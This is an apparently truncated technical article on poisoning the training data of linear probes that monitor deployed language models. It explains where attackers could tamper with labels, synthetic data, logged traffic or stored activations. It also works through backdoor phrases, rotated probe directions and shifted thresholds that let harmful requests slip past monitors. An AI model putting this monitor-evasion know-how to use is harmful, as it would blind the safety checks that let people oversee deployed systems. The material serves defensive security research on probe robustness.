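# Robustness of linear probes used to monitor AI systems against poisoned training data

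## Linear probes as monitors, and how their training data can be poisoned

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes as input the numbers a neural network computes on the way to its output. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio proposed linear probes in 2016 to find out what information each layer of a network holds. AI companies now also use them to monitor deployed language models. For example, a probe can flag a request for help with a cyberattack before the model answers.

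Like other classifiers, a probe learns from labelled examples. Data poisoning means adding, replacing or relabelling some of those examples to change what the classifier learns. Probes often learn from a few thousand examples or fewer, so an attacker who controls a small number of them may be able to change which texts the probe flags. In a jailbreak, by contrast, the attacker leaves the monitor unchanged and words a prompt to evade it.

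### From a text to a score

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes one vector of numbers per token, the activation. The length of this vector is its dimension d, typically several thousand in a large model. For many concepts, the activations of texts that involve the concept and of texts that do not lie roughly on two sides of a flat boundary. A linear probe is such a boundary. It gives an activation x the score

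s(x) = w·x + b

where w is a vector of d weights and b is a single number. The weight vector is the probe direction: moving an activation along w raises the score fastest, and moving it at right angles to w leaves the score unchanged.

To train a probe, a developer collects texts and labels each one positive (a cyberattack request, say) or negative. The developer runs each text through the model, whose parameters stay fixed, and records the activations at a chosen layer. A text of n tokens yields n vectors, which the developer reduces to one, usually by averaging them or keeping only the last. The developer then fits the w and b that best separate the two groups. Because the score is linear, scoring the average activation gives the same result as averaging the scores of the individual tokens.

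To turn scores into decisions, the developer sets a threshold τ and flags every text with s(x) > τ. Developers usually choose a tolerable false-positive rate, score harmless texts not used in training, and set τ so that only that share of them scores above it. With 10,000 harmless texts and a target of 0.1%, ten may exceed the threshold, so τ goes between the tenth and eleventh highest scores. The choice of harmless texts matters a good deal. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that a threshold set on one dataset does not carry over to another, and that its probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmful-sounding but benign prompts in an independent set.

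### Three ways to fit the weights

Write xᵢ for the activation of the i-th training text, yᵢ for its label (+1 or −1), and μ₊ and μ₋ for the mean activations of the positive and the negative class. The difference-of-means probe needs no optimisation at all:

w = μ₊ − μ₋,  b = −½ w·(μ₊ + μ₋)

The direction runs from one class mean to the other, and this value of b puts the boundary halfway between them. Researchers can also use the same vector as a steering vector, adding it to a model's activations to push its behaviour towards the concept.

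Ridge regression treats the labels as numbers to predict and minimises

Σᵢ (w·xᵢ + b − yᵢ)² + λ‖w‖²

The constant λ > 0 penalises long weight vectors. If X is the matrix with one activation per row, and both X and the label vector y have had their means subtracted, the solution is

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy

where I is the identity matrix. The penalty does necessary work here. When the dimension d exceeds the number of examples, which is common for probes, XᵀX has no inverse, and without λ infinitely many weight vectors would fit the data equally well. The formula also ties ridge regression to the simpler probe. The vector Xᵀy is proportional to μ₊ − μ₋, so ridge regression starts from the difference of means and then shrinks it along the directions in which activations vary most. As λ grows, this shrinking evens out and the ridge direction approaches the difference of means.

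Logistic regression with an L2 penalty minimises

Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))) + λ‖w‖²

and turns the score into a probability, 1/(1 + exp(−s)). It has no closed-form solution, so a computer finds w step by step. At each step an example pulls on the weights in proportion to 1/(1 + exp(yᵢsᵢ)), where sᵢ is its current score. Examples far on the correct side of the boundary hardly pull, and examples far on the wrong side pull at nearly full strength. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, describe logistic regression on one layer's activations as the baseline for activation monitoring.

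### Probes in use

Google DeepMind has put probes into user-facing versions of its language model Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them, which studied probes that detect prompts asking Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Security questions are hard for any classifier because defenders ask many of the same ones as attackers. For example, a student who wants to know how the 2017 Equifax breach worked should get an answer.

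Probes are attractive as monitors mainly because they are cheap to run. A probe reuses activations that the monitored model has already computed, whereas a second language model that reads every prompt could double the cost of serving the first. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a probe reading all layers of a model with 46 layers and activations of length 4,096 needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate language model with four billion parameters, which is small by current standards, needs about eight billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

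The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected is not linear, so the formulas above do not describe it. It passes each activation through a small neural network, takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. The plain linear probe, averaged over the whole prompt, missed 14% of short attack prompts, compared with 9% for the selected probe. When attacks were placed inside very long prompts, the linear probe missed 99% and the selected probe 3%, because averaging over all the tokens dilutes the signal from the few that matter. Part of the gap may come from the training set-up, which the team had tuned for larger probes. On a group of public datasets, their linear probe reached a median AUROC (the chance that a random positive example outscores a random negative one) of about 0.81, while ordinary logistic regression in earlier work reached roughly 0.95. The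 selected probe learns from the same examples as the linear one, so anyone who can tamper with those examples can affect it too.

Anthropic's monitor, built by Cunningham and colleagues, guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its first stage is a linear probe that scores every exchange while the model is still writing. In a month-long trial on production traffic from December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, a fine-tuned language model, and the two scores together led to a refusal in 0.05% of cases. Kramár and colleagues tested a similar cascade and found that a probe combined with Gemini 2.5 Flash missed fewer attacks than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, while sending it fewer than a tenth of the prompts, although many of their error bars overlap.

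In a cascade, a probe's false negatives are worse than its false positives. The second classifier can correct a false positive with some extra computation, but it never receives a harmful exchange that the probe scored too low. An attacker who wants harmful requests to pass therefore only needs to lower the probe's scores.

Developers have tried probes on several other tasks. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained them to recognise conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm, such as those about medical advice. At a false-positive rate of 1%, their best probe, which weights tokens by a learned rule, caught 43% of these conversations, and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. The probe used about a millionth as much compute as the language models. Goodfire, an interpretability company, says the Japanese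 firm Rakuten deployed Goodfire's probes to find personal data in text. *AASE* (2026) proposes probes for prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads) and for compliance with company policy. Anthropic had earlier trained linear probes on small, generic datasets to detect when a model with a deliberately planted hidden behaviour is about to misbehave.

### Where the training examples come from

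The developers' descriptions of their pipelines show where a third party, a supplier or an insider would have access to a probe's training data. The claims below about tampering are inferences from those descriptions, not reports of incidents.

Kramár and colleagues trained on 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attack prompts, 1,206 ordinary benign prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns of conversation. One percent of this set is about 32 examples. Their overview also lists benign security questions as training data but gives no separate count. Cybersecurity experts collected and labelled the short attacks. Outsiders have little access to such a collection unless the experts draw on public sources, but an employee or contractor with permission to edit it can change both texts and labels.

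The multi-turn conversations were synthetic, as is most of the training data for the other probes. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o invent high-stakes and low-stakes situations, then write user messages for each in varying tones, lengths and languages. Cunningham and colleagues also trained on generated exchanges. Using synthetic data avoids text written by anonymous authors, but the generated text depends on the prompts, any outside material included in them, and the generating model itself. Someone who can alter a prompt template can alter every example generated from it.

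Models also supply labels. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each synthetic text's stakes and its own confidence from 1 to 10, then dropped texts with stakes between 4 and 7 or confidence below 8. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no labels of their synthetic data with graded ones from an existing safety classifier, and found that both kinds worked about equally well. An attacker who tampered with a labelling model could corrupt many labels at once, and the errors would follow a pattern, since a model that misjudges one text about a subject will probably misjudge others. If the ratings were also used for filtering, the attacker could have inconvenient examples dropped. McKenzie and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels with their own on samples of their evaluation data and found close agreement. Such spot checks work well against errors spread evenly through the data, but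 less well against systematic errors in one rare type of text.

Developers use public datasets at several points, most often as a source of harmless text. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold so that their probe refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots. Contributors to such a collection, or the site that hosts it, could weaken a probe by changing the collection's content, without touching the training examples. Suppose planted texts with high scores make up slightly more than 0.1% of the supposedly harmless conversations. A developer who insists on a false-positive rate of 0.1% must then raise the threshold to the level of the planted texts, and real attacks with lower scores go through.

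Training data drawn from logged traffic includes text written by a product's users. Part of the benign training data for the Gemini probes was random traffic from one Google service, with personal details removed. Any user's prompt can end up in such a sample, and the whole sample is labeled "benign" because nearly all traffic is benign, without an expert judging each prompt. Random sampling still protects a large service fairly well, because an attacker would on average have to supply 1% of the traffic to supply 1% of the sample. The protection weakens when the developer draws from a smaller pool, such as conversations that a monitor has flagged or users have reported. Developers have good reason to use data from their own deployment. McKenzie and colleagues found that as few as 32 examples from deployment noticeably improved their probes, and the failure of thresholds to transfer is another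 reason to use local data. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rapid Poison* that material from outsiders can reach the training set of a type of safety classifier that is already deployed, though that classifier is a fine-tuned language model, not a linear probe.

Stored activations are the last data an attacker can poison before the probe is fitted. Kramár and colleagues recommend computing the activations once and saving them to disk to make trying new probes quicker. Anyone who can write to that disk can change the vectors directly, and inspecting the original texts later would not reveal the change.

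### What the attacker controls

The size of an attack is the contamination fraction ε, the share of training examples the attacker controls. In the mildest setting, the attacker can only add examples, as a user can when their conversations end up in a training set. If m poisoned examples join n clean ones, then ε = m/(n + m), and all the clean examples remain to counteract the poisoned ones.

An attacker who can replace examples has more power than one who can only add them. This attacker inspects all n examples and replaces εn of them, and can choose to remove exactly those that kept the probe's decision boundary in place. Statisticians call this strong contamination. In Peter Huber's older model, each example independently has a probability ε of coming from an arbitrary source, so the attacker cannot choose which clean examples are removed. A procedure that withstands strong contamination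 at a given ε also withstands added examples that make up the same share of the final dataset.

Label flips are a restricted form of replacement. The attacker changes the sign of yᵢ but leaves the text alone, so they are limited to activations that ordinary texts already produce. A dishonest labeller or a faulty labelling model can introduce label flips.

The share ε refers to the whole training set, but an attacker can put all the poisoned examples in one class. If 32 examples labeled benign were added to the Gemini training set, they would be 1% of all examples and 2.6% of the benign prompts. For a difference-of-means probe, 2.6% is the relevant figure because the fit computes each class mean separately.

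What an attacker can do also depends on whether they control activations or only text. An attacker who controls activations can insert any vector, including one far longer than the model would ever produce. An attacker who controls only text must find text that produces a useful activation, and the model limits which activations are possible. Knowledge of the model makes this search easier. McKenzie and colleagues built their probes on Llama-3.3-70B, whose weights are public, so anyone with the hardware can compute a candidate text's activation before submitting it. The weights of Gemini and Claude are not public, so an outsider would have to guess, or experiment on another model and hope that the result transfers.

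Even so, an attacker who controls only text can have considerable influence over what a probe learns. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* found that removing the passages that gave the behaviour away in words lowered the AUROC of probes for behaviours such as sycophancy by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. Much of what those probes had learned was in the wording, which an author of training texts controls. Most mathematical guarantees against poisoning allow the attacker to choose arbitrary vectors, so they also hold against text-only attackers but may overstate the damage such attackers can do.

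### What the attacker is trying to achieve

An attacker's crudest aim is to lower the probe's overall accuracy. A monitor that flags too many harmless prompts is expensive or unusable, and its operators may respond by raising the threshold, which lets more attacks through. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) associates this aim with label flipping. Operators will see the damage if they test the probe on data that the attacker has not also poisoned.

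A less noticeable attack makes the probe miss detections only on a chosen class of inputs, such as a subject, language or format. For instance, only 41 of the training examples for the Gemini probes were multi-turn attacks, so an attacker who wanted the probe to miss such attacks would have few clean examples to outweigh. When the class consists of inputs containing a feature the attacker chose, such as a rare phrase, the learned rule is a backdoor, and accuracy on inputs without the feature doesn't change.

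A linear probe can hold only a simple sort of backdoor. Suppose that the phrase shifts the activation of a text from x to x + v. The score then changes by

s(x + v) − s(x) = w·v

which does not depend on x. To hide attacks, the attacker needs a probe direction for which w·v is negative and large enough to bring their scores below τ. The phrase lowers the scores of harmless texts by the same amount, but since those were below the threshold anyway, no decision changes and nobody has cause to notice. In a real model v varies somewhat from text to text, and the phrase works less evenly than the formula implies.

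Some attackers may want to corrupt the probe's direction w rather than its decisions, because researchers also use probe directions as concept activation vectors, which explain a model's predictions, and as steering vectors. Suppose activations have two coordinates, the first tracking deception and the second fiction, and every deceptive text in the training set happens to be a story. The positive examples lie at (1, 1) and the negative ones at (−1, −1), so the perpendicular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) both classify every example correctly. An attacker can therefore turn the probe from (1, 0) to (0, 1) without reducing its accuracy on texts of this kind. A researcher who takes the new direction for the model's representation of deception will be measuring fiction, and steering the model away from it will produce fewer stories but the same amount of deception.

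## How far a few injected points move a probe

The number of poisoned examples needed to turn a probe depends on how the developer fits it. For a difference-of-means probe, the number can be calculated in one line of arithmetic. For ridge and logistic regression, it depends heavily on the penalty λ, and a single example can be enough when the penalty is weak.

### Moving a class mean

Suppose the positive class has n clean activations with mean μ₊. An attacker adds k vectors, all at the point μ₊ + ru, where u is a direction of length 1 and r is a distance. The new class mean is

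(nμ₊ + k(μ₊ + ru)) / (n + k) = μ₊ + (kr/(n + k)) u

Adding k vectors at distance r from the mean of a class with n clean examples moves that mean by kr/(n + k). Because w = μ₊ − μ₋, the probe direction moves by the same amount. If the added vectors lie in different places, only their average displacement counts, so the attacker does best by putting them all in one spot. The formula sets no limit on r, so a single vector can move the mean of 1,000 examples any distance if it is long enough.

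Suppose a training set has 1,000 activations in each class, each with d = 4,096 coordinates. Each class follows a normal distribution with variance 1 in every direction, and the class means are 4 apart. The attacker places every poisoned vector 64 from the mean of its class. Clean activations lie at about the same distance, because 4,096 squared deviations averaging 1 add up to 4,096, whose square root is 64, so a check on distances alone would not expose the poison. But a clean activation's deviation is spread over all the coordinates, while the attacker puts the full 64 into one direction, which creates a cluster that robust mean estimators can search for.

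Ten poisoned vectors in the positive class, about 1% of it, move its mean by 10 × 64/1,010 = 0.63. If they point at right angles to the line between the class means, the probe direction turns by the angle whose tangent is 0.63/4, or 9 degrees. With 53 vectors, 5% of the class, the mean shifts by 3.22 and the probe turns 39 degrees. Aiming the same 53 vectors partly back toward the negative class would increase the turn to 54 degrees, the angle whose sine is 3.22/4.

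The attacker can also place the vectors in the direction opposite the concept, beyond the negative class. Then 67 of them, 6.3% of the positive class, move the positive class's mean by 4.02. This cancels the separation of 4 between the class means, which the probe relies on to detect the concept.

Label flips move the probe much less. If someone relabels 53 randomly chosen positive examples as negative, each lies about 64 from the negative mean, but their sideways deviations are independent and largely cancel. Their average is only 4 from the negative mean, which is the distance between the classes. The flips therefore move the negative mean by 53 × 4/1,053 = 0.20 towards the positive one and shorten w from 4 to 3.8, without systematically turning it. An attacker who instead relabels the 53 positive examples farthest out in a chosen sideways direction can turn the probe, but only by about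 3 degrees, because the top 5% of a normal distribution lies on average 2 standard deviations above the mean.

### Poison compared with sampling error

These angles assume that the clean class means are known exactly. In practice the developer estimates them from a finite sample, and Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, give the resulting error. If Σ₊ and Σ₋ are the covariance matrices of the two classes, which describe how activations vary in each direction, a difference of means has covariance

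Σ₊/n₊ + Σ₋/n₋

In the example, the squared error is 1/1,000 + 1/1,000 = 0.002 in each direction, which adds up to 8.2 over 4,096 directions. The estimated w therefore misses the true w, which has length 4, by about 2.9. Even without an attacker, the probe direction is about 36 degrees away from the true line between the class means.

Ten sideways vectors add little to this error. Errors at right angles combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the angle to the true direction grows only from 35.6 to 36.2 degrees. With 53 vectors it reaches 47 degrees. Relative to the estimated clean direction, 10 vectors turn the probe by 7 degrees instead of 9, and 53 turn it by 33 instead of 39, because noise makes the estimated direction longer than the true one.

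Sampling error is still a poor guide to what poison can do, because it is spread over thousands of directions. In any one direction picked beforehand, it is typically about 0.045. Ten poisoned vectors produce a shift of 0.63 in a single direction the attacker chooses, which is 14 times as much. In this setting, ten examples do little to make the probe worse overall but a lot to make it respond to a particular feature.

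### What a turned direction costs

For normally distributed scores, the accuracy of a linear classifier depends only on the mean and variance of the scores in each class and on the threshold, as a theorem restated by Schnoor and colleagues shows. When both classes have variance 1 in every direction and lie 4 apart, a probe turned by an angle θ sees them only 4 cos θ apart. With the best threshold its accuracy is

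Φ(2 cos θ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The cosine falls slowly at first. Accuracy is 97.7% with no turn, 97.6% at 9 degrees and 94.0% at 39 degrees. A developer who expects accuracy in the mid-nineties would have little reason to suspect the last figure.

The loss of accuracy can be even smaller. A turn lowers accuracy by adding variation along u to the scores, so almost no accuracy is lost if ordinary texts hardly vary along u. This is likely when u represents something rare, such as an unusual phrase. Suppose the attacker adds ten vectors to the negative class, each with a component of 64 along u, so that w gains a component of −0.63 in that direction. A phrase that moves an activation by about 13 along u then brings an average positive text down to the decision boundary. That shift is only a fifth of the distance between a typical activation and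 its class mean. The probe would still be at least 97.5% accurate in tests on texts without the phrase.

Injected vectors can also move the threshold of a difference-of-means probe, because shifting a class mean shifts the boundary halfway between the means. In one case, 53 vectors placed along the concept direction, on the side away from the negative class, leave the probe's direction unchanged but move the boundary 1.6 towards the positive class. The probe then misses 35% of positive texts instead of 2.3%.

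A developer can prevent this by setting the threshold on clean, harmless texts held out of training. The table compares the two choices, leaving out sampling error.

| Vectors added to the positive class | Turn | Accuracy at the best threshold | Positives missed, halfway boundary | Positives missed at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0° | 97.7% | 2.3% | 18% |
| 10 sideways | 9° | 97.6% | 2.7% | 19% |
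| 53 sideways | 39° | 94.0% | 29% | 49% |
| 53 along the concept | 0° | 97.7% | 35% | 18% |

The last column matters most for monitors, which have to keep false positives rare. Turning the probe by 39 degrees lowers accuracy by less than 4 points, but at a false-positive rate of 0.1% it raises the share of missed attacks from 18% to 49%. This is because a strict threshold lies far out in the tail of the harmless scores, where a modest loss of separation greatly increases the share of attacks missed.

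### Ridge regression

Ridge regression has an exact formula for the shift. Let A = XᵀX + λI, as in the closed-form solution, and leave out b for simplicity. The clean solution satisfies Aw = Xᵀy. Adding k copies of an activation x with label y changes the equations to

(A + k xxᵀ) w′ = Xᵀy + k y x

and solving for the difference gives

w′ − w = [k (y − w·x) / (1 + k xᵀA⁻¹x)] A⁻¹x

The factor y − w·x measures how badly the clean probe fits the new example, so an example it already fits has no effect. Multiplying by A⁻¹ enlarges the components of x along which clean activations vary little, since changing the probe in those directions barely affects its fit to the clean data. The denominator makes the effect level off. As k grows, the new score w′·x approaches y, so each further copy changes the probe less.

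With a large λ, A⁻¹ is close to I/λ and the weights are small, so each example contributes about yx/λ regardless of the current fit, just as it would to a mean. Schnoor and colleagues showed that, with balanced classes and their scaling, the ridge weights approach half the difference of means as λ grows. They also found that FastCAV, a recent method that takes the vector from the overall mean to the mean of the concept class, gives this same vector when the classes are balanced. In experiments on synthetic data, the classification error of ridge regression approached that of difference of means and FastCAV as λ grew.

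Because the directions coincide, ten sideways vectors also turn a strongly penalised ridge probe by 9 degrees. The penalty is strong in this sense when λ is well above the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX, which is roughly the number of examples times the variance in the most variable direction. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so reaching this limit may require a very large penalty.

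### A bound for logistic regression

For logistic regression, a short argument limits how far poison can move the weights. The argument is simplest with the objective that Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, use, which averages the losses instead of summing them:

F(w) = average of log(1 + exp(−yᵢ w·xᵢ)) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

This is the earlier objective divided by the number of examples N, so λ here is 2/N times the earlier λ. To include b, one can treat it as the weight of an extra coordinate that always equals 1.

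Let w be the clean solution, and let g be the average gradient of the clean losses at w. Because w minimises F, the gradient of F is zero there, so g = −λw. Now let poisoned examples make up a fraction ε of the training set, with average gradient p. At the old solution the new objective has the gradient

(1 − ε)g + εp + λw = ε(λw + p)

One example's gradient has length q‖x‖, where q = 1/(1 + exp(y w·x)) lies between 0 and 1. If no activation is longer than R, then p is no longer than R, and the whole gradient is no longer than ε(λ‖w‖ + R). The penalty makes the objective curve upwards at a rate of at least λ in every direction, so the new minimum w′ lies within the gradient's length divided by λ:

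‖w′ − w‖ ≤ ε(‖w‖ + R/λ)

This covers an attacker who adds examples. For one who replaces a fraction ε of them, the same reasoning gives 2εR/λ.

The bound is informative when the penalty is very strong. All scores are then close to zero, every q is close to ½, and w is the difference of means divided by 4λ. In the 4,096-dimensional example, w has length 1/λ and R is about 64. Ten added vectors make up 0.5% of the training set, so they can move w by at most 0.005 × 65/λ = 0.32/λ, which turns it by no more than 19 degrees. The actual turn is 9 degrees. The bound is about twice as large because it uses q = 1 where q is close to ½.

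The bound is useless when the penalty is weak. One baseline in Gao and colleagues sets λ to 1 divided by the number of training examples, which is 0.0005 for 2,000 examples. R/λ is then 128,000, so the bound allows ten poisoned vectors to move w by more than 600, although the clean w is only a few units long.

### Wrong labels and long vectors

The size of an example's pull, q‖x‖, explains which attacks work on logistic regression. A wrong label affects only q, which cannot exceed 1. If the score of an example labelled positive falls from −3 to −30, q rises only from 0.95 to 1. Ridge regression has no such cap, because its squared loss makes the pull proportional to |y − w·x|, which grows from 4 to 31 between the same two scores.

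Neither method caps the length ‖x‖, and doubling it doubles the pull on the weights at a given q. The direct pull on b is q, whatever the vector's length. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, write the logistic gradient in this form and point out that examples with a high loss can dominate the fit. Once the probe scores a long vector correctly, q drops and the pull fades. The most damaging vector is therefore a long one whose label contradicts the concept, since the probe can score it correctly only by ceasing to track the concept.

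When there are more dimensions than examples, a probe can fit a wrong label with only a small change to its weights. If N activations are linearly independent, which requires d ≥ N, the equations w·xᵢ = yᵢ have a solution for every choice of labels. The probe can therefore use whatever is peculiar to a mislabeled activation to fit its label exactly, with zero training error. In the example, the component of an activation orthogonal to the span of the other 1,999 has length about √(4,096 − 1,999) ≈ 46, so changing its fitted value from +1 to −1 moves w by about 2/46 ≈ 0.04. The shortest w that fits all the labels has length about 0.57, so one flipped label turns it by about 4 degrees, compared with 1.5 degrees for the estimated difference of means.

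Real probes often work under similar conditions. Gao and colleagues tested whether a linear classifier could perfectly separate the training data in each of 28 layers for six datasets, and it could in 152 of the 168 cases. This shows that zero training error is normal for such data and is weak evidence that the labels are correct. It does not show that the classifier could have fitted arbitrary labels, because the test used the correct ones.

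Under the weak penalty λ = 0.0005, a single vector can then leave the probe no better than chance on new texts. The vector is labelled positive but lies 64 from the positive mean, directly against the concept. A probe that gave the concept no weight could still classify the 2,000 clean examples by their chance features. It would fit them so well that q would be only about 0.003 for each. Their combined pull towards using the concept would be roughly 2,000 × 0.003 × 2 = 12, where 2 is the distance of each class mean from the midpoint. The poisoned vector lies 62 from the midpoint and has a q of ½, so it would pull the other way with a force of 31. The fitted probe therefore gives the concept a weight slightly below zero, and it makes no training errors.

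The same vector shortens the difference of means by under 2%. It also does little to a logistic probe with a stronger penalty, reducing the weight on the concept by about 4% at λ = 5. Gao and colleagues propose choosing λ by validation accuracy, from a range that would extend up to 5 for a training set of 2,000. Choosing λ this way would favour a penalty of that strength here, because the weakly penalised probe fails on any clean data it was not trained on.

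Some attacks move a weakly penalised probe less than they move a difference of means. The ten sideways vectors turn the difference of means by 9 degrees but the weakly penalised probe by only about 1 degree. They carry a positive label, and the clean probe already gives them a clearly positive score, so their q is small from the start. An attacker therefore needs to know how the developer fits the probe before choosing where to put the poison.

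### Influence functions

Between the worst-case bound and a full refit lies an approximation called the influence function, which estimates how the weights change when one example gains a little weight in the training set. Koh and Liang derive it by adding ε times the loss of the new example to the objective. At the old solution w the gradient of F is zero. If H is the matrix of second derivatives of F at w, then near w the gradient of the new objective is approximately

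HΔ + ε × (gradient of the new example's loss)

where Δ is the change in w. Setting this to zero and solving for Δ gives the influence function. For k copies of an example (x, y) added to N clean ones, a logistic probe moves by

Δ ≈ (k/N) q y H⁻¹x

H⁻¹ gives more weight to directions in which clean activations vary little, as A⁻¹ does in ridge regression. The formula requires no retraining, so an attacker can use it to search for effective examples to inject, and a developer can use it to rank existing training examples.

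Koh and Liang froze all but the last layer of an image-recognition network and trained that layer to tell dogs from fish, which amounts to training a linear probe on the network's final features. The training set had 1,800 images, and the probe classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. For each of those 591, they tried to cause an error by changing one training image too slightly for a person to notice, while keeping its label. They succeeded for 57% of them. Changing two training images raised this to 77%, and changing ten caused errors on all but one.

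Each of those attacks targeted a single test image, so the figures do not show that one altered image ruined the probe as a whole. In a separate test, one altered training image flipped the probe's predictions on 16 of 30 pictures of the same dog. The changes were tiny in the pixels but large in the features, where they moved the training image about as far as a typical image is from its class mean, along directions of low variance.

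The approximation becomes inaccurate when dimensions are many and examples few. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, trained logistic regression on fixed features of images, emails and sounds, removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples, and compared the predicted change with an actual refit. The influence function usually predicted too small a change. Its error comes from H, which it treats as constant even though removing an example also removes that example's share of the curvature. For a single example the correction is a division by 1 − h, where

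h = p(1 − p) xᵀH⁻¹x

Here p is the probability that the probe assigns to the positive class, and H is summed over the examples instead of averaged. The leverage h measures how much an example determines its own fitted score. The correction doubles the estimate at h = 0.5 and multiplies it by ten at h = 0.9. A strong penalty brings h close to zero, and the two estimates then agreed in the experiments.

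The error changes sign when someone adds an example instead of removing one. The influence function gives only the numerator of the ridge formula above, and the denominator makes the true shift smaller. An attacker who plans with a clean probe will therefore overestimate the effect of adding a point, while a developer who audits a poisoned probe will underestimate the effect of removing it. Rubinstein and Hopkins observed this underestimate after adding a mislabelled picture of a car to a training set of cars and trucks. The corrected version of the influence function came close to the true effect of removing the picture.

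The correction can also underestimate the effect of poison in a tight cluster. The corrected estimate for a group is the sum of the estimates for its members, and the accuracy guarantee requires different examples to point in nearly unrelated directions, which identical vectors do not. Suppose ten copies have a leverage of 0.09 each. The correction raises each copy's estimate by about 10%, so their sum also rises by about 10%. Removing all ten together requires dividing by 1 − 0.9, which multiplies the estimate by ten. Rubinstein and Hopkins do not expect their method to be a secure general defence against poisoning.

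### How much clean directions vary

Gao and colleagues measured how much probe directions change when clean training data changes. They paired three language models with six datasets, giving 18 combinations and 768 layers in total. For each layer, they randomly dropped 20% of the data, refitted the probe, and repeated this 20 times. They computed the absolute cosine between every pair of directions and averaged over pairs and layers. A value of 1 means the direction never changed.

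| Fit | Median stability over the 18 combinations | Approximate angle |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.99 | 8° |
| Logistic regression, penalty chosen by validation | 0.90 | 26° |
| Logistic regression, fixed weak penalty | 0.81 | 36° |

The order fits the formulas, since a weak penalty lets the direction depend on peculiarities of individual examples. The difference of means was the most stable method but also the least accurate. In the main six-model benchmark, it scored about 7 percentage points below the tuned logistic probe when averaged over layers, so developers have a reason to prefer the less stable fit.

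The same test on the 4,096-dimensional example would give the difference of means a stability of 0.92. The measured value is higher, which suggests that sampling error is a smaller problem in these real datasets, either because real activations vary mainly in a few directions or because the classes are larger or farther apart. If so, poison would stand out more against the ordinary variation between fits.

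A probe that is highly stable under random deletion can still be vulnerable to an attacker. Dropping 20% of the examples at random removes ordinary points from all sides of the mean, so their effects largely cancel. The 53 vectors that turn the difference of means by 39 degrees make up only 2.6% of the training set, but they all shift the mean in the same direction.

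## What makes a probe easy or hard to poison

The same proportion of poisoned data can severely damage some linear classifiers and barely affect others. With 3 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones, the best attacks known in 2023 raised the test error of an undefended spam filter by 32 percentage points, but raised that of an undefended classifier of handwritten digits by less than 3. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported these figures in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* and identified which properties of the data explain the difference.

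Suya and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the clean data and the training method, can only add examples, and wants the highest possible error on ordinary test data. The added examples must come from a permitted set, such as images whose pixel values lie in the valid range. The researchers measure the amount of poison as a share of the clean examples, so their 3% is 2.9% of the final training set.

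### The optimal attack in one dimension

Suya and colleagues solve one case exactly. Each example is a single number x with a label y of +1 or −1. The two classes are equally common and follow normal distributions with centres γ₁ < γ₂ and the same standard deviation σ. The classifier is the sign of wx + b, where w can only be +1 or −1, and training minimises the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y(wx + b)). This loss is zero for examples on the correct side of the boundary and at least 1 away from it, and it grows linearly as examples fall short of that margin. The attacker may add points with either label anywhere between −u and u. The midpoint between the class centres lies within this range, at least 1 from each end.

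The theorem says that the attacker does best by putting all the poison at the two ends of the range, with positive labels at −u and negative labels at u. If the poison is heavy enough, training picks w = −1 and the classifier gets nearly everything wrong, with an error of Φ((γ₂ − γ₁)/2σ). Otherwise the attacker can only slide the boundary by some distance s, and the error is

½Φ((γ₁ − γ₂ + 2s)/2σ) + ½Φ((γ₁ − γ₂ − 2s)/2σ)

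When the classes are centred at −2 and 2 with σ = 1, as far apart as in the earlier examples, 3% poison slides the boundary by 0.12 and raises the error only from 2.28% to 2.36%. The distance u does not affect s, because the hinge loss limits each example's influence on b.

To reverse the classifier, the poison must raise the loss of the correct classifier (w = +1) above that of the reversed one (w = −1). On the clean data, their average losses are 0.08 and 3.00. The poison adds ε(1 + u) to the loss of the correct classifier and nothing to that of the reversed one, so training produces the reversed classifier once ε(1 + u) exceeds 2.92. The table applies the theorem to this case and three variations.

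| Class centres | σ | Permitted range | Clean error | Poison needed to reverse the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±2 | 1 | ±64 | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| ±1 | 1 | ±64 | 15.9% | 2.5% |
| ±2 | 2 | ±64 | 15.9% | 4.1% |
| ±2 | 1 | ±10 | 2.3% | 27% |

Narrowing the permitted range has by far the largest effect. Halving the separation has the same effect on clean error as doubling the spread, but it makes the classifier much easier to reverse.

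The all-or-nothing outcome comes partly from restricting w to two values. A real weight vector can also shrink or rotate, and Suya and colleagues leave that case open. They do show that as the training set grows, the damage from the best attack on it approaches the damage from the best attack on the underlying distribution. This result requires a strongly convex loss (which an L2 penalty provides), enough data for training losses to match true losses, and an error rate that changes smoothly with the weights.

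### A bound for many dimensions

In many dimensions, Suya and colleagues project everything onto w, the weight vector that clean training would produce. Three quantities then matter:

Sep = |w·μ₊ − w·μ₋|

SD = √(p₊Var₊ + p₋Var₋)

Size = max w·x − min w·x over the permitted x

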